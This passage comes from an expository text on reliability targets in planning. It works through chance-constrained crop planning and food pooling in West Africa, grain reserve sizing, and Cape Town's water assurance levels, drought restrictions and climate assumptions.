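The extra cost of replacing the chance constraint with CVaR also depends on the tail. Deo and Murthy show that as reliability rises, the relative extra cost vanishes with light tails but approaches a nonzero constant with heavy tails. In the example, if demand is normal, requiring the CVaR of need minus supply to be at most zero adds 5% to the supply at 95% reliability and 3% at 99.9%. Under the power law, it adds 15% at every level. Deo and Murthy also give a simple search that scales the CVaR plan back to nearly the optimum for both kinds of tail.

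Distributionally robust constraints can be far more expensive. The last row of the table is for a planner who trusts the mean and standard deviation and nothing else, and who therefore needs

$$x \ge \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

At 99.9% that is almost four times the supply needed for normal demand. Deo and Murthy find the same kind of exponential increase for two other common families, which contain every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. Families that fix the distribution of each separate demand, and some built on other measures of distance, avoid this increase and raise the cost by at most a constant or logarithmic factor.

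All this assumes that the planner knows the tail of the distribution. In a transport example with 1,000 samples, Deo and Murthy found that plans fitted to the samples fell well short of every target above 99%, and that no target brought the true failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The Berlin study also had 1,000 scenarios. When Buchholz and colleagues planned the synthetic networks for "100%" reliability, covering the highest demand in the sample at every step, between 763 and 893 MWh a year still went unmet in the new scenarios. To meet stricter targets, Deo and Murthy take plans for reliability levels that the data can support and extend them along the predicted growth curve. This works if demand beyond the record follows the same pattern as demand within it.

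## Growing enough food in West Africa: average harvests against reliability targets

A heating operator that wants more reliability can run another boiler, but a farmer has to commit land before the rains come, and a drought hits any extra hectares as hard as the rest. *Risk-adjusted decision making can help protect food supply and farmer livelihoods in West Africa* (Leip, Rovenskaya and Wildemeersch, 2024) compares three ways of planning: meeting people's calorie needs on average, meeting them with a stated probability, and sharing harvests between regions.

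The model divides the farmland of 16 countries, from Mauritania to Cameroon, into nine regions labelled A to I, grouping places that tend to be dry at the same time. Each region can grow only maize and rice, which must supply 2,360 kilocalories per person per day, with no storage or imports. Yields for 2017 to 2036 follow a straight-line trend fitted to the years 1981 to 2016, with normally distributed variation around it.

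Population and yield trends are harder to assign probabilities to, so the analysis uses scenarios for them. In the high-pressure scenario, the population grows from 251 to 417 million while yields stay level. In the low-pressure scenario, the population stays level while yields keep rising. In the stationary scenario, neither changes.

### From average yields to a reliability target

For region $k$ in year $t$, let $x_{j,k,t}$ be the hectares planted with crop $j$, $Y_{j,k,t}$ the yield in tonnes per hectare, $a_j$ the calories in a tonne and $d_{k,t}$ the calories people need. The average-based plan is the cheapest planting that fits on the region's arable land and satisfies

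$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}[Y_{j,k,t}]\, x_{j,k,t}\, a_j \ge d_{k,t}.$$

The second strategy replaces this with a chance constraint at reliability level $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_j Y_{j,k,t}\, x_{j,k,t}\, a_j \ge d_{k,t} \;\Big|\; t \le T_{\text{fin}}\Big) \ge \alpha.$$

Each simulation stops at $T_{\text{fin}}$, the year of the first catastrophic harvest. The probability pools all the years up to then, so a plan can pass with some years below the target if others are above it.

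With a single crop, one can see what the target costs in land. Suppose yields have mean $m$ and a standard deviation of $v$ times the mean. Then $x$ hectares meet the need with probability $\alpha$ when

$$x \ge \frac{d}{a\,m\,(1 - z_\alpha v)}.$$

If $v$ is 12%, a 90% target takes 18% more land than the average-based plan and a 99% target takes 39% more. Unlike in the heating oil example, the variation grows with the planted area, so adding land for safety also adds some risk. If $v$ were above 43%, no amount of land would give 99% reliability.

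Chance constraints like this one are hard to solve directly, so Leip and colleagues charged the plan a penalty $\rho$ for every missing calorie and searched for the penalty that produced the desired reliability. They interpret $\rho$ as the marginal cost of strengthening the food guarantee. In the one-crop example, with a planting cost of $c$ per hectare, the best plan satisfies

$$c = \rho\, a\, \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mathbf{1}_{\text{short}}\big],$$

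where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{short}}$ is 1 in years with a shortage and 0 otherwise. The corresponding rule for heating oil involved only the probability of a shortage. Here the yield matters too, because an extra hectare produces least in the years when people need it most. Under the 99% plan, it yields only 68% of its average in a year of shortage.

Region B's maize yielded about 1.98 tonnes per hectare in 2016 and cost $281 per hectare to grow, so a year's food for one person cost about $34. With these figures and $v$ at 12%, a planner who chooses a 90% target implicitly values the loss of that food at about $425, and one who chooses a 99% target values it at about $4,900.

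### What the targets achieved

When regions planned for average yields, seven of the nine had a shortage in half of all years, because the yield distributions are symmetric and a harvest is as likely to be below average as above it. The shortages reached about 30% of a region's needs. In the other two regions, H and I, which correspond to densely populated Nigeria, production never met demand, so reliability was 0%.

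In the stationary scenario, seven regions could reach a 90% target and six could reach 99%. For West Africa as a whole, the targets had these effects compared with the average-based plan:

| Scenario | Target | Extra cultivation cost | Reduction in average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure | 90% | 14% | 6.8% |
| Low-pressure | 99% | 29% | 7.8% |
| High-pressure | 90% | 8% | 3.0% |
| High-pressure | 99% | 12% | 3.4% |

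In the low-pressure scenario, moving from a 90% to a 99% target doubles the extra cost and cuts the shortfall by only one more percentage point. The targets still work well wherever there is spare land. In the one-crop example, a 90% target removes 86% of the average shortfall and a 99% target removes 99% of it. The reductions in the table are in nearly the same ratio, which suggests that the 99% target removes almost all the shortfall it can. If so, more than nine-tenths of the shortfall in the model is in places where the target can't help.

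A region can raise its reliability by planting more land or by switching to a crop that yields more calories per hectare. In region D, a million kilocalories of maize cost about $50 to grow at 2016 yields. Once the land runs out, the region can replace maize with rice, which gives 45% more calories per hectare, but each additional million kilocalories then costs about $144. Rice yields also vary more from year to year. The study's supplement shows regions D, E and G making this switch over time under the 99% target.

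Regions H and I have neither option, because the average-based plan already uses all their land and maize there yields at least as many calories as rice for less than half the cost. The 99% target therefore leaves their plans unchanged. Averaged over the population, reliability under a nominal 99% target is 52% in the low-pressure scenario and 43% in the high-pressure one.

This also helps explain why reliability looks cheaper in the high-pressure scenario. With more people to feed, regions use more of their land even when they plan for average harvests, so they have less land left to spend money on.

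The penalty method makes the failure easier to miss. Berlin's operator would have known that reliability above 97% was out of reach, because the solver found no schedule. A model that penalizes shortfalls always returns a plan, even if that plan is to plant everything and still fall short every year, so anyone using it has to check whether the plan meets the reliability target.

The reliability target applies to each region separately. If six regions with independent harvests each have a 99% chance of growing enough food in any given year, the chance that none of them runs short in 20 years is only 30%. A joint constraint on the whole period is especially suitable for irrigation and storage, since these investments last for many harvests. Such a model can also include the probability that wasted surplus stays below a threshold. Leip and colleagues penalize surplus only through the cost of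 planting the land used to grow it.

### Sharing the harvest

In the third strategy, regions plan together in pools. The model adds up each pool's harvests and needs, and penalises a shortage only if the total harvest is below the total need. When all nine regions share one pool, reliability reaches 99% in both the low-pressure and high-pressure scenarios, and shortages almost disappear. Total cultivation cost stays fairly stable because the pool can grow food where it is cheapest. Small pools, however, cost more than separate regions.

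Pooling helps in two separate ways. First, it reduces the risk from bad weather. If nine equal regions have independent yields that each vary by 12%, their average yield varies by only 4%, and meeting a 99% reliability target takes 10% more land instead of 39%.

The other is a permanent transfer of food from regions with spare land to regions without enough. Regions H and I fall short every year, so the pool supplies them regularly. The study excludes imports from outside West Africa, but the pool in effect allows unrestricted imports from within it.

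Pooling seems to help more by moving food to where land is short than by averaging out weather. Leip and colleagues tried two ways of forming pools. When they grouped neighbouring regions, all nine had to cooperate to reach 99% in the high-pressure scenario. When they matched productive regions with struggling ones, however far apart, pools of two were enough. Two regions can't average out much weather, so most of the gain must come from the transfer of food.

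That makes the guarantee depend more on trade than on the weather. When the pool has enough food in total, a shortage in any part of it is a distribution problem. The model assumes no such problems occur and includes no transport costs or export bans. If the surplus regions stopped shipping food, reliability in H and I would drop back to zero.

The insurance part assumes that yields in different regions are independent. Leip and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their pooling results an upper bound. In its announcement, their institute, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), omitted that qualification and reported that cooperation could virtually eliminate food shortages.

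*Cost and benefits from regional cooperation on grain reserves* (Kornher and Kalkuhl, 2015) provides a check on the assumption that countries' harvests are independent, using grain data for 18 West African countries from 1980 to 2014. Its figures imply that regional production would have varied by about 3.2% around its trend if the harvests had been independent, and by almost 9% if they had all risen and fallen together. The actual figure was 4.5%, which is closer to independence, but the difference matters for a strict target. If harvests are normally distributed, a plan with just enough margin for 99% reliability at 3.2% variation would be about 95% reliable at 4.5%, so the region would fall short one year in 20 instead of one in 100.

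Sharing food between countries is hardest in bad years. Kornher and Kalkuhl tested a rule under which countries export only what they have above their usual supply. Trade made shortages much less frequent, but it barely reduced the emergency stock the region needed, because very few countries would have had anything to export in 2007, the year of the largest regional shortfall. Even with complete market integration, regional consumption would have fallen below 95% of its trend in three of the 35 years.

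### A minimum income for farmers

A region can have enough food while its farmers run out of money, so Leip and colleagues added a second guarantee, for farmers' income. Farmers pay a share $\tau$ of their profits, between 1% and 10%, into a contingency fund every year. If the harvest is catastrophic, the fund tops up their income to 90% of a reference profit $\bar I$, the profit they could expect in the year before the fund started. The reference profit grows with the population.

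If $I$ is the actual profit in the catastrophic year, the payout is

$$(1-\tau)\max\{0,\; 0.9\,\bar I - I\}.$$

The fund starts with no money. It is solvent if its accumulated contributions cover the payout after the first catastrophe.

Suppose expected profit is 100, contributions are 5% and a catastrophe cuts profit to 40. The payout is 47.5, and the fund needs ten normal years before it can afford this. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if catastrophes come once in 100 years, and about 60% if they come once in 20 years.

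The simulations gave similar results. When the funds covered only the worst 1% of harvests and farmers contributed at least 5%, eight of the nine regional funds had a solvency probability above 90%. When they covered the worst 5%, only one region reached 90% with a 5% contribution, and only three did with 10%. A higher food target can also weaken the income guarantee. Raising the target usually increased production and therefore contributions, but in region G it pushed farmers towards a crop with higher yields and lower profits, which made the fund less solvent.

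In the model, an insolvent fund keeps paying farmers by borrowing, and Leip and colleagues expect foreign aid, credit or reinsurance to cover the debt. The minimum income is therefore only as reliable as that outside funding, and the model does not include a probability that the funding will arrive.

The guarantee also doesn't protect farmers in ordinary bad years. Planting costs stay the same when the harvest is poor, so profits fall faster than yields. With region B's maize yield, price and cost, profit drops below 90% of its expected level before yield has fallen 5% below average. If yields vary by 12%, this happens in about a third of years, but the fund pays only in the worst 1% to 5%.

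Pooling the regional funds has a less obvious effect than pooling food. A catastrophe in any member region triggers a payout, so a pool makes its first payout sooner than a separate fund would. If each region has a 5% chance of catastrophe per year, the average wait is 20 years for one region, about 10 for two and less than 3 for nine. A pool of two collects twice as much money per year, but for only about half as long before the first payout. In the simulations, small pools were less likely to be solvent than separate funds. Larger ones did better, because more regions with normal harvests were paying in when one region needed help. A single pool of all nine raised the solvency probability by 3.3 percentage points in the low-pressure scenario and 15.4 in the high-pressure one.

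This measure is somewhat unfair to pools because it compares a young shared fund after its first payout with much older separate funds. Pooling looks better when measured by debt. With full pooling, the average debt per person after an insolvency was 5.7 times smaller in the low-pressure scenario and 7.5 times smaller in the high-pressure one. But even the full pool could not reliably fund its own payouts.

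The most productive regions pay most of the cost, because contributions depend on profits. If premiums matched risk, a region with frequent crop failures would pay more. Here it pays less if its farmers earn less, and regions with large, steady profits subsidise the others. That may be fair, but it gives the steady regions a reason to stay out. Leip and colleagues note that at first only weaker members joined the African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool set up by the African Union. They suggest that productive regions might join if they saw how hunger in neighbouring regions affects them, or that taxpayers in general could contribute alongside farmers.

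### Which way the other assumptions push

Because the model leaves out storage, it overstates how much planting reliability requires. In the one-crop example, the 99% plan grows 39% more food than people need in an average year, and none of the surplus is carried over. Storing some of it for a bad year could let the region plant less. Storage would not help regions H and I, which have no surplus to store.

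Leaving out imports makes shortages look larger than they are. The region produced nearly 24 million tonnes of rice in 2023 and imported another 10 million, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Filière riz* (2026). Leip and colleagues excluded imports because they think long-term food security has to depend on domestic production. There is some support for this view. Exporting countries restricted sales during the 2007–2008 food crisis, as Kornher and Kalkuhl note, and *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) describes trade as both a buffer against harvest failures and a way for them to spread. But unreliable imports are still better than none, and the penalty $\rho$ is meant to include the cost of emergency imports.

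The restriction to two crops probably matters most for the headline result. Adding a crop to a least-cost plan can't make the plan worse, so leaving out millet and sorghum overstates both the costs and the shortages. The model also leaves out cassava and yams, of which Nigeria is the world's largest producer. By Kornher and Kalkuhl's figures, Nigeria produces about 127 kilograms of grain per person a year, or roughly 1,250 kilocalories a day, which wouldn't feed the country without the other foods Nigerians eat. The model also assumes that arable land covers 22.4% of the surface everywhere. If densely populated areas farm a larger share, as one would expect, the deficits in H and I are smaller than the study reports.

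Other simplifications have the opposite effect. In the model, maize and rice can take over all the arable land, including land that now grows cocoa or cotton. The model also assumes that yields keep improving as they have in the past, and that the variation around the trend stays constant even as the climate changes. Leip and colleagues accept that this may have made their projections too optimistic.

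Assessing the 99% target also relies on the tail of a distribution fitted to 36 harvests. In a statistical test, the data were consistent with a normal distribution for 15 of the 18 combinations of crop and region, but 36 harvests provide little evidence about a one-in-100 harvest. *Robust Crop Planning under Uncertainty* (2025) takes the more cautious, distributionally robust approach to yields, prices and costs, and its model can include separate constraints for severe crop failures.

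The zero reliability in Nigeria is therefore best read as a result about maize and rice on a fixed area of land. The target fails there for the more general reason that setting a required probability doesn't add land, however good the yield forecast. The remaining shortage has to be met by storage, trade or other crops.

### Grain reserves

Eaton (1980), in *A Systems Analysis of Grain Reserves*, studied the reliability of grain storage using methods from the design of water reservoirs. Eaton simulated many possible series of world harvests and estimated how large the worst shortages might be, including those lasting several years. A stock that covers any single bad year may run out if a second follows. Leip and colleagues assume that one year's weather doesn't affect the next, so their model would understate this risk if it included storage.

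Eaton found no single best size for a reserve, because more security always takes more grain. He also noted that separate national stocks need more grain in total than one shared stock. Kornher and Kalkuhl estimated the difference for West Africa. They set the floor at 95% of each country's usual consumption and sized the reserves to cover the largest shortfall in their 35 years of data. If supply includes both production and imports, separate national reserves would need 3.79 million tonnes, while a shared one would need 2.45 million, or 35% less. If it includes only production, the saving is 41%. The saving falls to about 25% if the floor is 99% of usual consumption, because small shortfalls then count too, and many countries have those at the same time.

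Kornher and Kalkuhl's floor depends on how much a country's people usually eat, not on how many calories they need. A country whose people eat too little every year can therefore meet it without any reserve, as long as they don't eat much less than usual. Nigeria has the steadiest grain supply of all 18 countries relative to its trend, yet the two Nigerian regions in the planting study have zero reliability.

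If every country contributed the same share of its consumption to the pool, Nigeria would have to hold 1.01 million tonnes, slightly more than the 0.98 million it would need alone, so it could reasonably refuse to join. In the planting study, by contrast, Nigeria is the main recipient of the pool's food. Guinea's contribution would almost double, from about 52,000 tonnes to 97,000. If contributions instead followed each country's own need for a reserve, every country would save 35%.

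Sizing a reserve to the worst recorded shortfall is a worst-case rule, but it also implies a probability. If years are independent and alike once the trend is removed, next year has a 1 in 36 chance of being worse than all of the last 35, so a full reserve is about 97% reliable. Mgomezulu, Phiri and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of rule in *Determining optimal stock of grain for national food security in Malawi*, with a floor at 95% of trend consumption but only ten years of data. By the same reasoning, their reserve would fail about one year in 11. They recommend 316,350 tonnes to offset the historical shortfalls, plus larger emergency stocks, and conclude that Malawi lacks the space and money to store it all. They propose holding part of the reserve as contracts to buy grain later, which replaces the risk of a bad harvest with the risk that a seller doesn't deliver.

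West Africa already has a shared grain reserve, run since 2016 by the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In October 2026 it held just over 69,000 tonnes against an original target of 400,000, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 41 millions de personnes en situation d'insécurité alimentaire (Ministre)*. The amount held was less than 3% of the shared stock Kornher and Kalkuhl calculated. Forecasts for the 2026 lean season had put up to 52.2 million people at risk of acute food insecurity. At 2,360 kilocalories a day each, the grain would feed that many people for two days.

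The regional reserve is the third line of defence, after local and national stocks, and has intervened 27 times since it began. allAfrica's *La CEDEAO veut renforcer l'efficacité et la pérennité de sa réserve régionale* reports that ECOWAS is revising its storage strategy and wants predictable funding and clearer criteria for intervening. ECOWAS (2026) is also drafting rules for a fund that would release money or food after sudden shocks, based on preset triggers. The World Bank is more sceptical of regional reserves, given their past difficulties, and favours small national ones. These are easier to manage, but they lose the saving from pooling, and a country that is short every year would soon empty its own.

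## Cape Town's water: different probabilities for different users

The West African planning model applied one reliability target to every region, but South Africa ranks the uses of its water. The law sets aside water for basic human needs and for rivers, and the government supplies other uses at a reliability level that depends on the use. Three dry years, from 2015 to 2017, tested this arrangement in and around Cape Town.

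### The Reserve and the levels above it

South Africa's *National Water Act* (1998) calls the protected amount the Reserve. It is the quantity and quality of water needed to give a basic supply to everyone who depends on a river, dam or aquifer, or soon will, and to protect its ecosystems. The basic supply covers drinking, preparing food and personal hygiene, and 2001 regulations set it at 25 litres per person per day.

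The Act's definition of the Reserve contains no reliability level. Instead, the Reserve has legal priority. The minister must determine it for each significant water resource, and every public body must give effect to it in any decision under the Act. A water user, such as a farmer, whose business suffers severely because a new licence allows less water than before can claim compensation, but not for any part of the reduction needed to provide for the Reserve.

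Legal priority doesn't increase the amount of water in a dam. The Reserve protects water only at the source, so municipalities still have to treat it and pipe it to people.

Assurance levels, or reliability levels, apply to water above the Reserve. The government's *South Africa Yearbook 2024/25* (GCIS) gives 99.5% for power generation, which it treats as strategically important, and 90% for agriculture. OECD's *Water Security in Cape Town, South Africa* reports the same two figures from the water department's strategic plan. Cities generally get 98%.

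| User | Assurance level | Supply fails on average | Chance of at least one failure in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power generation | 99.5% | 1 year in 200 | 5% |
| Cities | 98% | 1 year in 50 | 18% |
| Irrigation | 90% | 1 year in 10 | 65% |

The last column is calculated as if years were independent, which is optimistic for a system of dams because one dry year leaves less water for the next.

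These levels are individual chance constraints linked by an order of priority. Let $W$ be the water available in a year once the Reserve has its share, and let $p$, $c$ and $f$ be the amounts allocated to power stations, cities and farms. If power stations come first and farms last, the three promises are

$$\mathbb{P}(W \ge p) \ge 0.995, \qquad \mathbb{P}(W \ge p + c) \ge 0.98, \qquad \mathbb{P}(W \ge p + c + f) \ge 0.90.$$

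Farms get their full amount only in years when cities and power stations already have theirs. So in at least 90% of years all three users have a full supply, and the planner needs no extra margin to cover them all at once.

Suppose a system yields at least 100 units of water in 90% of years, at least 85 in 98% and at least 70 in 99.5%. If every user insisted on 98%, the government could allocate only 85 units. If farms accept 90%, it can allocate all 100, say 10 to power stations, 60 to the city and 30 to farms. Farmers have a reason to accept the greater risk, because they typically pay less for water with lower assurance, according to the City of Cape Town's *Water Outlook 2018 Report* (2018).

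The same numbers determine who loses water first. In a year with 80 units, the farms lose 20 of their 30 and nobody else loses anything. With 60 units, the farms get nothing and the city is 10 short. Because this rationing rule is part of the promise, users can know it before they plant an orchard or build a power station, whereas the village council in the opening example had to find a rule after a bad harvest.

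### Three dry years

Cape Town draws most of its water from the Western Cape Water Supply System, a network of six main dams. At the time of the drought the city used about 64% of the system's water, farms 29% and other towns 7%. The national water department sets the allocations and decides on restrictions for the whole system, and the city adds its own rules for residents.

The dams store water from wet years for use in dry ones. The largest, Theewaterskloof, needs two average winters to fill, so a run of dry winters does far more damage than a single one. Inflow to the dams was 54% of the long-term average in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 40% in 2017. The 2017 inflow of 283 million cubic metres was less than Cape Town's normal allocation of 324 million, even before farm use and evaporation.

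The city rates the drought as a 1-in-590-year event. By that estimate, it was far rarer than the droughts covered by the 98% guarantee, and also rarer than those covered by the 99.5% guarantee for power stations. But the city's inflow record starts in 1928, which is too recent to estimate the frequency of such a rare drought by counting. The estimate depends instead on the shape of a fitted distribution and on the assumption that today's climate is the same as the one that produced the record.

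The restrictions tightened over two years:

| Date | Dam level | New restriction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 55% | City limits garden watering to certain days and hours |
| September 2016 | 62% | Department requires all users to cut by 20% |
| June 2017 | 19% | City bans watering with drinking water and urges people to use at most 100 litres a day |
| September 2017 | 38% | Department requires cuts of 40% for urban users and 50% for farms |
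| December 2017 | 34% | Department raises the cuts to 45% and 60% |
| February 2018 | 26% | City lowers the daily limit to 50 litres per person |
| October 2018 | 76% | City raises the limit to 70 litres |
| December 2018 | 70% | City raises the limit to 105 litres |

Cape Town cut its water use by 41%, short of the required 45%, and farms cut theirs by about 57%, short of the required 60%. The city's restricted allocation for 2018 was 178 million cubic metres, 146 million less than normal, while the farms' allocation fell by 86 million, from 144 million to 58 million. The city's allocation therefore fell more in volume, although farms lost a larger share of theirs.

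The cuts did not follow the strict order of priority in the formulas. All users together lost about 242 million cubic metres. Under strict priority, the farms would have lost their whole 144 million and the towns and city only 28% of their normal allocation. The department instead cut everyone and cut farms harder. That is probably the better rule, since the last of an orchard's water can save trees that take years to replace, while a city can start by using less on lawns and swimming pools. But it means that assurance levels indicate the order of the cuts in a severe drought and give users only a rough idea of their size.

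Farms lost their supply early because the department stopped releases to each irrigation board once it reached its allocation. By the end of February 2018, farms were getting almost nothing. WWF South Africa put the losses in Western Cape agriculture at R5.9 billion and 30,000 jobs. Farmers had paid less for water in return for the risk of cuts, but many farm workers lost their income without having agreed to that risk or received a discount for it.

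Users had to cope with the shortage almost entirely by using less water, because little extra supply was available. A group of farmers near Grabouw released about 7 million cubic metres from their own dam to the city, enough for two weeks at its restricted rate of use. All the extra sources together, including groundwater and springs, added just over 12 million cubic metres in 2018, while close to average rain that year added 624 million.

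Better management might have made the cuts milder. A preliminary analysis found that if everyone had kept to the documented allocations and operating rules, the dams could have been about 55% full at the end of winter 2017, instead of 38%. The difference is about 150 million cubic metres, or ten months of the city's restricted allocation. The City of Cape Town cautions that the 55% figure is theoretical and that any operator would have been unlikely to reach it. Still, an assurance level calculated for a well-run system overstates the reliability of a less well-run one.

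### Fifty litres a day, in rich and poor households

The limit of 50 litres a day per person covered all the water a person used, whether at home, at work or at school. At that limit, four million people would use 200 million litres a day. Businesses and public bodies used about 150 million, so the total would be 350 million, which was 100 million below the city's target. The city deliberately aimed low because residents had overshot every earlier limit. They overshot this one too, and daily use settled at around 500 million litres. Subtracting business use leaves about 87 litres per person, including leaks.

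The city can't meter individuals, so it enforced the daily limit of 50 litres per person through a household cap of 10,500 litres a month, or 350 litres a day. The cap matched the personal limit only for a household of seven. An average household of 3.2 people could use more than twice the limit per person and stay under the cap, and someone living alone could use 350 litres a day. In a household of ten, each person had 35 litres, which is above the legal minimum of 25 but well below the personal limit.

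The city could fit households that used too much water with a device that shut off the supply once they reached a daily allowance. It installed about 1,500 of these a week between October 2017 and July 2018. Complaints about dry taps then surged, mostly from homes that had undetected leaks or had used up the day's water. The city also lowered the pressure in whole zones where use was high, in some cases until the zone had only a partial supply. A careful household could therefore lose water because its neighbours used too much.

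Until July 2017, every household got its first 6,000 litres a month free. After that, only households registered as indigent got free water, and at the strictest restriction levels their free amount covered the full 10,500 litres. This protected the poorest registered households from the punitive tariffs, but families slightly too well off to register had to start paying for water that had been free.

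Consumption was already very unequal. Informal settlements held about 15% of Cape Town's households and used about 5% of its domestic water. Savelli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2023), in *Urban water crises driven by elites' unsustainable consumption*, modelled use across five income groups. They estimated that the richest 14% of residents used 51% of the water, and that the 62% who lived in informal settlements or had low incomes used 27%. By these estimates, the richest group used more than eight times as much water per person as the poorer residents.

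Most of the possible savings were therefore in richer homes, and much of the actual saving seems to have come from them. In the first half of 2018, the number of high-consuming households fell by 61% among those not registered as indigent and by 44% among those that were. High use in many homes came from leaks, which cost money to repair, so the smaller fall among indigent households doesn't show that they were less willing to save.

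The rich therefore lost the most water in litres, but poorer households suffered more hardship. A household with a pool and a garden can halve its use and still wash and cook as before, and Savelli and colleagues point out that the wealthiest could also turn to private sources such as boreholes. A household that already used little could cut only the water it needed for washing, cooking and cleaning. The shortfall $[G]_+$ counts all of these litres equally unless the planner sets the floor at the level of basic needs, as the Reserve does.

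### Why restrictions come more often than once in 50 years

In practice, Cape Town residents should expect water restrictions more often than the one year in 50 that 98% assurance seems to imply. The City encourages the 1-in-50 reading by explaining that restrictions become necessary in droughts of 1-in-50-year severity or worse.

One reason is that a dam manager has to act before knowing how the drought will turn out. Suppose the dams are low at the end of winter in 8% of years, and one time in four the following winter is dry too. A severe shortage then occurs in 2% of years, which matches the 98% guarantee. If the city waits, it will need a 40% cut in the second year. Each percentage point it saves in the first year reduces that cut by one point.

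Suppose also that hardship grows with the square of the cut, so that one cut of 40% is much worse than four of 10%. With an early cut of $m$ per cent, the expected hardship is

$$m^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(40 - m)^2.$$

This is lowest at $m = 8$, where it equals 320, compared with 400 if the city does nothing. A sensible city therefore imposes an 8% restriction about one year in 12. Three times out of four, the next winter is wet enough that the restriction turns out to have been unnecessary, but this does not mean the guarantee has failed.

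The City of Cape Town's *Cape Town Water Outlook* (2026) takes this approach and recommends early restrictions even if they later prove unnecessary. The past year shows how hard it is to time them. At the end of October 2025 the dams were about 85% full and the forecast was dry, so the city convened its restrictions committee in November. Then a flood in the autumn of 2026 raised dam levels by 10 to 30 percentage points within a week. Single storms increasingly determine the season's total, which makes the forecasts even less useful.

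Restrictions also outlast the dry weather, because the dams need time to refill. The city's own restrictions began in January 2016 and were still in force at the end of 2018. If every 1-in-50-year drought brought three years of restrictions, residents would live under them 6% of the time.

The assurance level is calculated from river flows, so it covers only drought and leaves out other risks to the water supply. A tunnel that carries 40% to 60% of the city's water on most days needs to close for inspection, and the city plans mild restrictions for part of that closure. One important pipeline runs at about 60% of its design capacity. Twice in five years, floods have made the water at some sources temporarily too muddy to treat.

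### A higher target after the drought

In its 2019 water strategy, the city raised its planned assurance from 98% to 99.5%, so that the guarantee would fail once in 200 years rather than once in 50. It planned to do this by supplementing the dams with groundwater, treated wastewater and desalinated seawater. It did not try to cover every drought, which would be unaffordable according to the City of Cape Town's *Cape Town Water Strategy*.

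The price of the higher level looked modest. In the public draft of the strategy, the City of Cape Town (2019) described it as an insurance premium of R1.2 billion over ten years. That was a fifth of the cost of the new supplies, or about R2.50 per person per month. The final version raised the premium to R2.7 billion, or about R5.60 per person per month for the same population.

The case for paying it has since become stronger, because residents still use less water than they did before the drought. The City of Cape Town's *Cape Town Water Outlook* (2025) puts total use at about 160 litres per person per day, compared with 200–225 before the drought. People water their gardens less, so there is less left to cut. The city now expects a cut of more than 20% to hurt households significantly and believes that one of more than 30% is no longer possible. Yet the regional system's planning rules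 are still based on the assumption that a 30% cut is fairly easy to achieve.

The city has already used up much of its ability to cut water use in a shortage. A 45% cut from 210 litres leaves 115, but from 160 it leaves only 88. Even if the assurance level had stayed at 98%, the guarantee would have become worse for residents, because the years in which it fails would now be harder to get through.

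The new supplies are late and expensive. The city first planned to have about 300 million litres a day of new capacity by 2030. In 2025 it expected to finish by the end of 2031, and in 2026 by the end of 2036. The latest delay comes mainly from the desalination plant, whose site conflicts with the port authority's changing plans. The estimated cost of desalinated water rose from R24 per cubic metre in 2019 to R50 in 2025, and that of recycled wastewater from R12 to R30. The city expects bulk water to cost about R18 per cubic metre once the whole programme is in place, compared with R7.38 now. Bulk water makes up about 14% of what customers pay for water and sanitation, so this increase alone would add roughly 20% to the average bill.

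Demand grew by 5% in the 2025/26 financial year, before the new supplies were available. This was more than twice the rate in the city's plans, despite a city campaign to save water. The city attributes most of the growth to a long, dry summer. It expects to reach the limit of its allocation from the regional system within two years. In a report quoted by the Mail & Guardian, it warned that if demand growth did not slow, the city would have to build sooner or adjust its assurance target.

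### Same probability, milder climate

The city still plans for 1-in-200-year assurance, but it now assumes less severe climate change. The 2019 strategy used the 90th percentile of projected impact, so the plan would be good enough for nine out of ten projections. (The text of the 2025 outlook gives this figure as the 95th percentile, but its charts use the 90th.) The 2025 outlook moved to the 50th percentile, which covers half of the projections, and the 2026 outlook keeps it there.

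To see why this weakens the guarantee, write $\theta$ for the future climate and $d$ for the amount of water the city wants to be able to supply. The promise is really

$$\mathbb{P}(W \ge d \mid \theta) \ge 0.995,$$

and it has no definite meaning until the planner chooses $\theta$. The 99.5% describes the luck of the weather within a given climate. The percentile describes how many of the possible climates the promise covers.

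This example assumes that yearly supply is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 and a mean of 150 in the past, 140 under the median projection, and 120 under the 90th-percentile projection. The largest demand a plan can serve is the assumed mean minus 2.576 standard deviations for 99.5% assurance, or minus 2.054 for 98%. The last three columns give the chance of a shortage each year if the city lets demand grow to that limit.

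| Stated assurance and assumed climate | Demand it can serve | Shortage if climate stays as in the past | Shortage in median climate | Shortage in dry climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5%, 90th percentile | 81.4 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 98%, 90th percentile | 89.2 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 99.5%, 50th percentile | 101.4 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| 98%, no climate change | 119.2 | 2% | 8.3% | 48% |

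Moving from the 90th to the 50th percentile lets the city serve 20 more units of demand without building anything, and the stated assurance is still 99.5%. But if the dry climate arrives, supply falls short about one year in nine, which is slightly worse than what irrigators are promised. Even if the dry climate has only a 20% chance and the median climate has the other 80%, the overall risk of a shortage is 2.5% a year, or one year in 39 instead of the guaranteed one in 200.

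The second row is stricter than the third, although its stated probability is lower. A city that openly returned to 98% and kept the cautious climate forecast would promise more than one that kept 99.5% and adopted the median forecast. In this example, that is true whenever the two projected means differ by more than about half a standard deviation. Hydrologists would have to estimate the difference for Cape Town's dams, but a reader who sees only "1 in 200" can't tell which forecast the city used.

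A distributionally robust constraint would require the floor to hold in every climate in a specified set. The 90th-percentile plan comes close to this, because a plan that works in a very dry climate also works in milder ones. The median plan would meet the floor in the drier half of the projections only by luck.

The City of Cape Town has accepted an even lower level of assurance for the next few years. It says that until about 2030 its assurance will remain at 1 in 50 years with no allowance for climate change, which corresponds to the last row. A return to 1 in 200 by then looks optimistic, because 178 million of the programme's 305 million litres a day are not due until 2031 or later.

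The city says it uses the milder forecast because it has seen no "step change" (a sudden, lasting drop in rainfall), its original assumptions were demonstrably conservative, and the median brings its method closer to that of other parts of government. In 2025 it called the change a slight relaxation. In the 2026 edition it dropped the word "slight" and added that planning for severe climate change would not be affordable.

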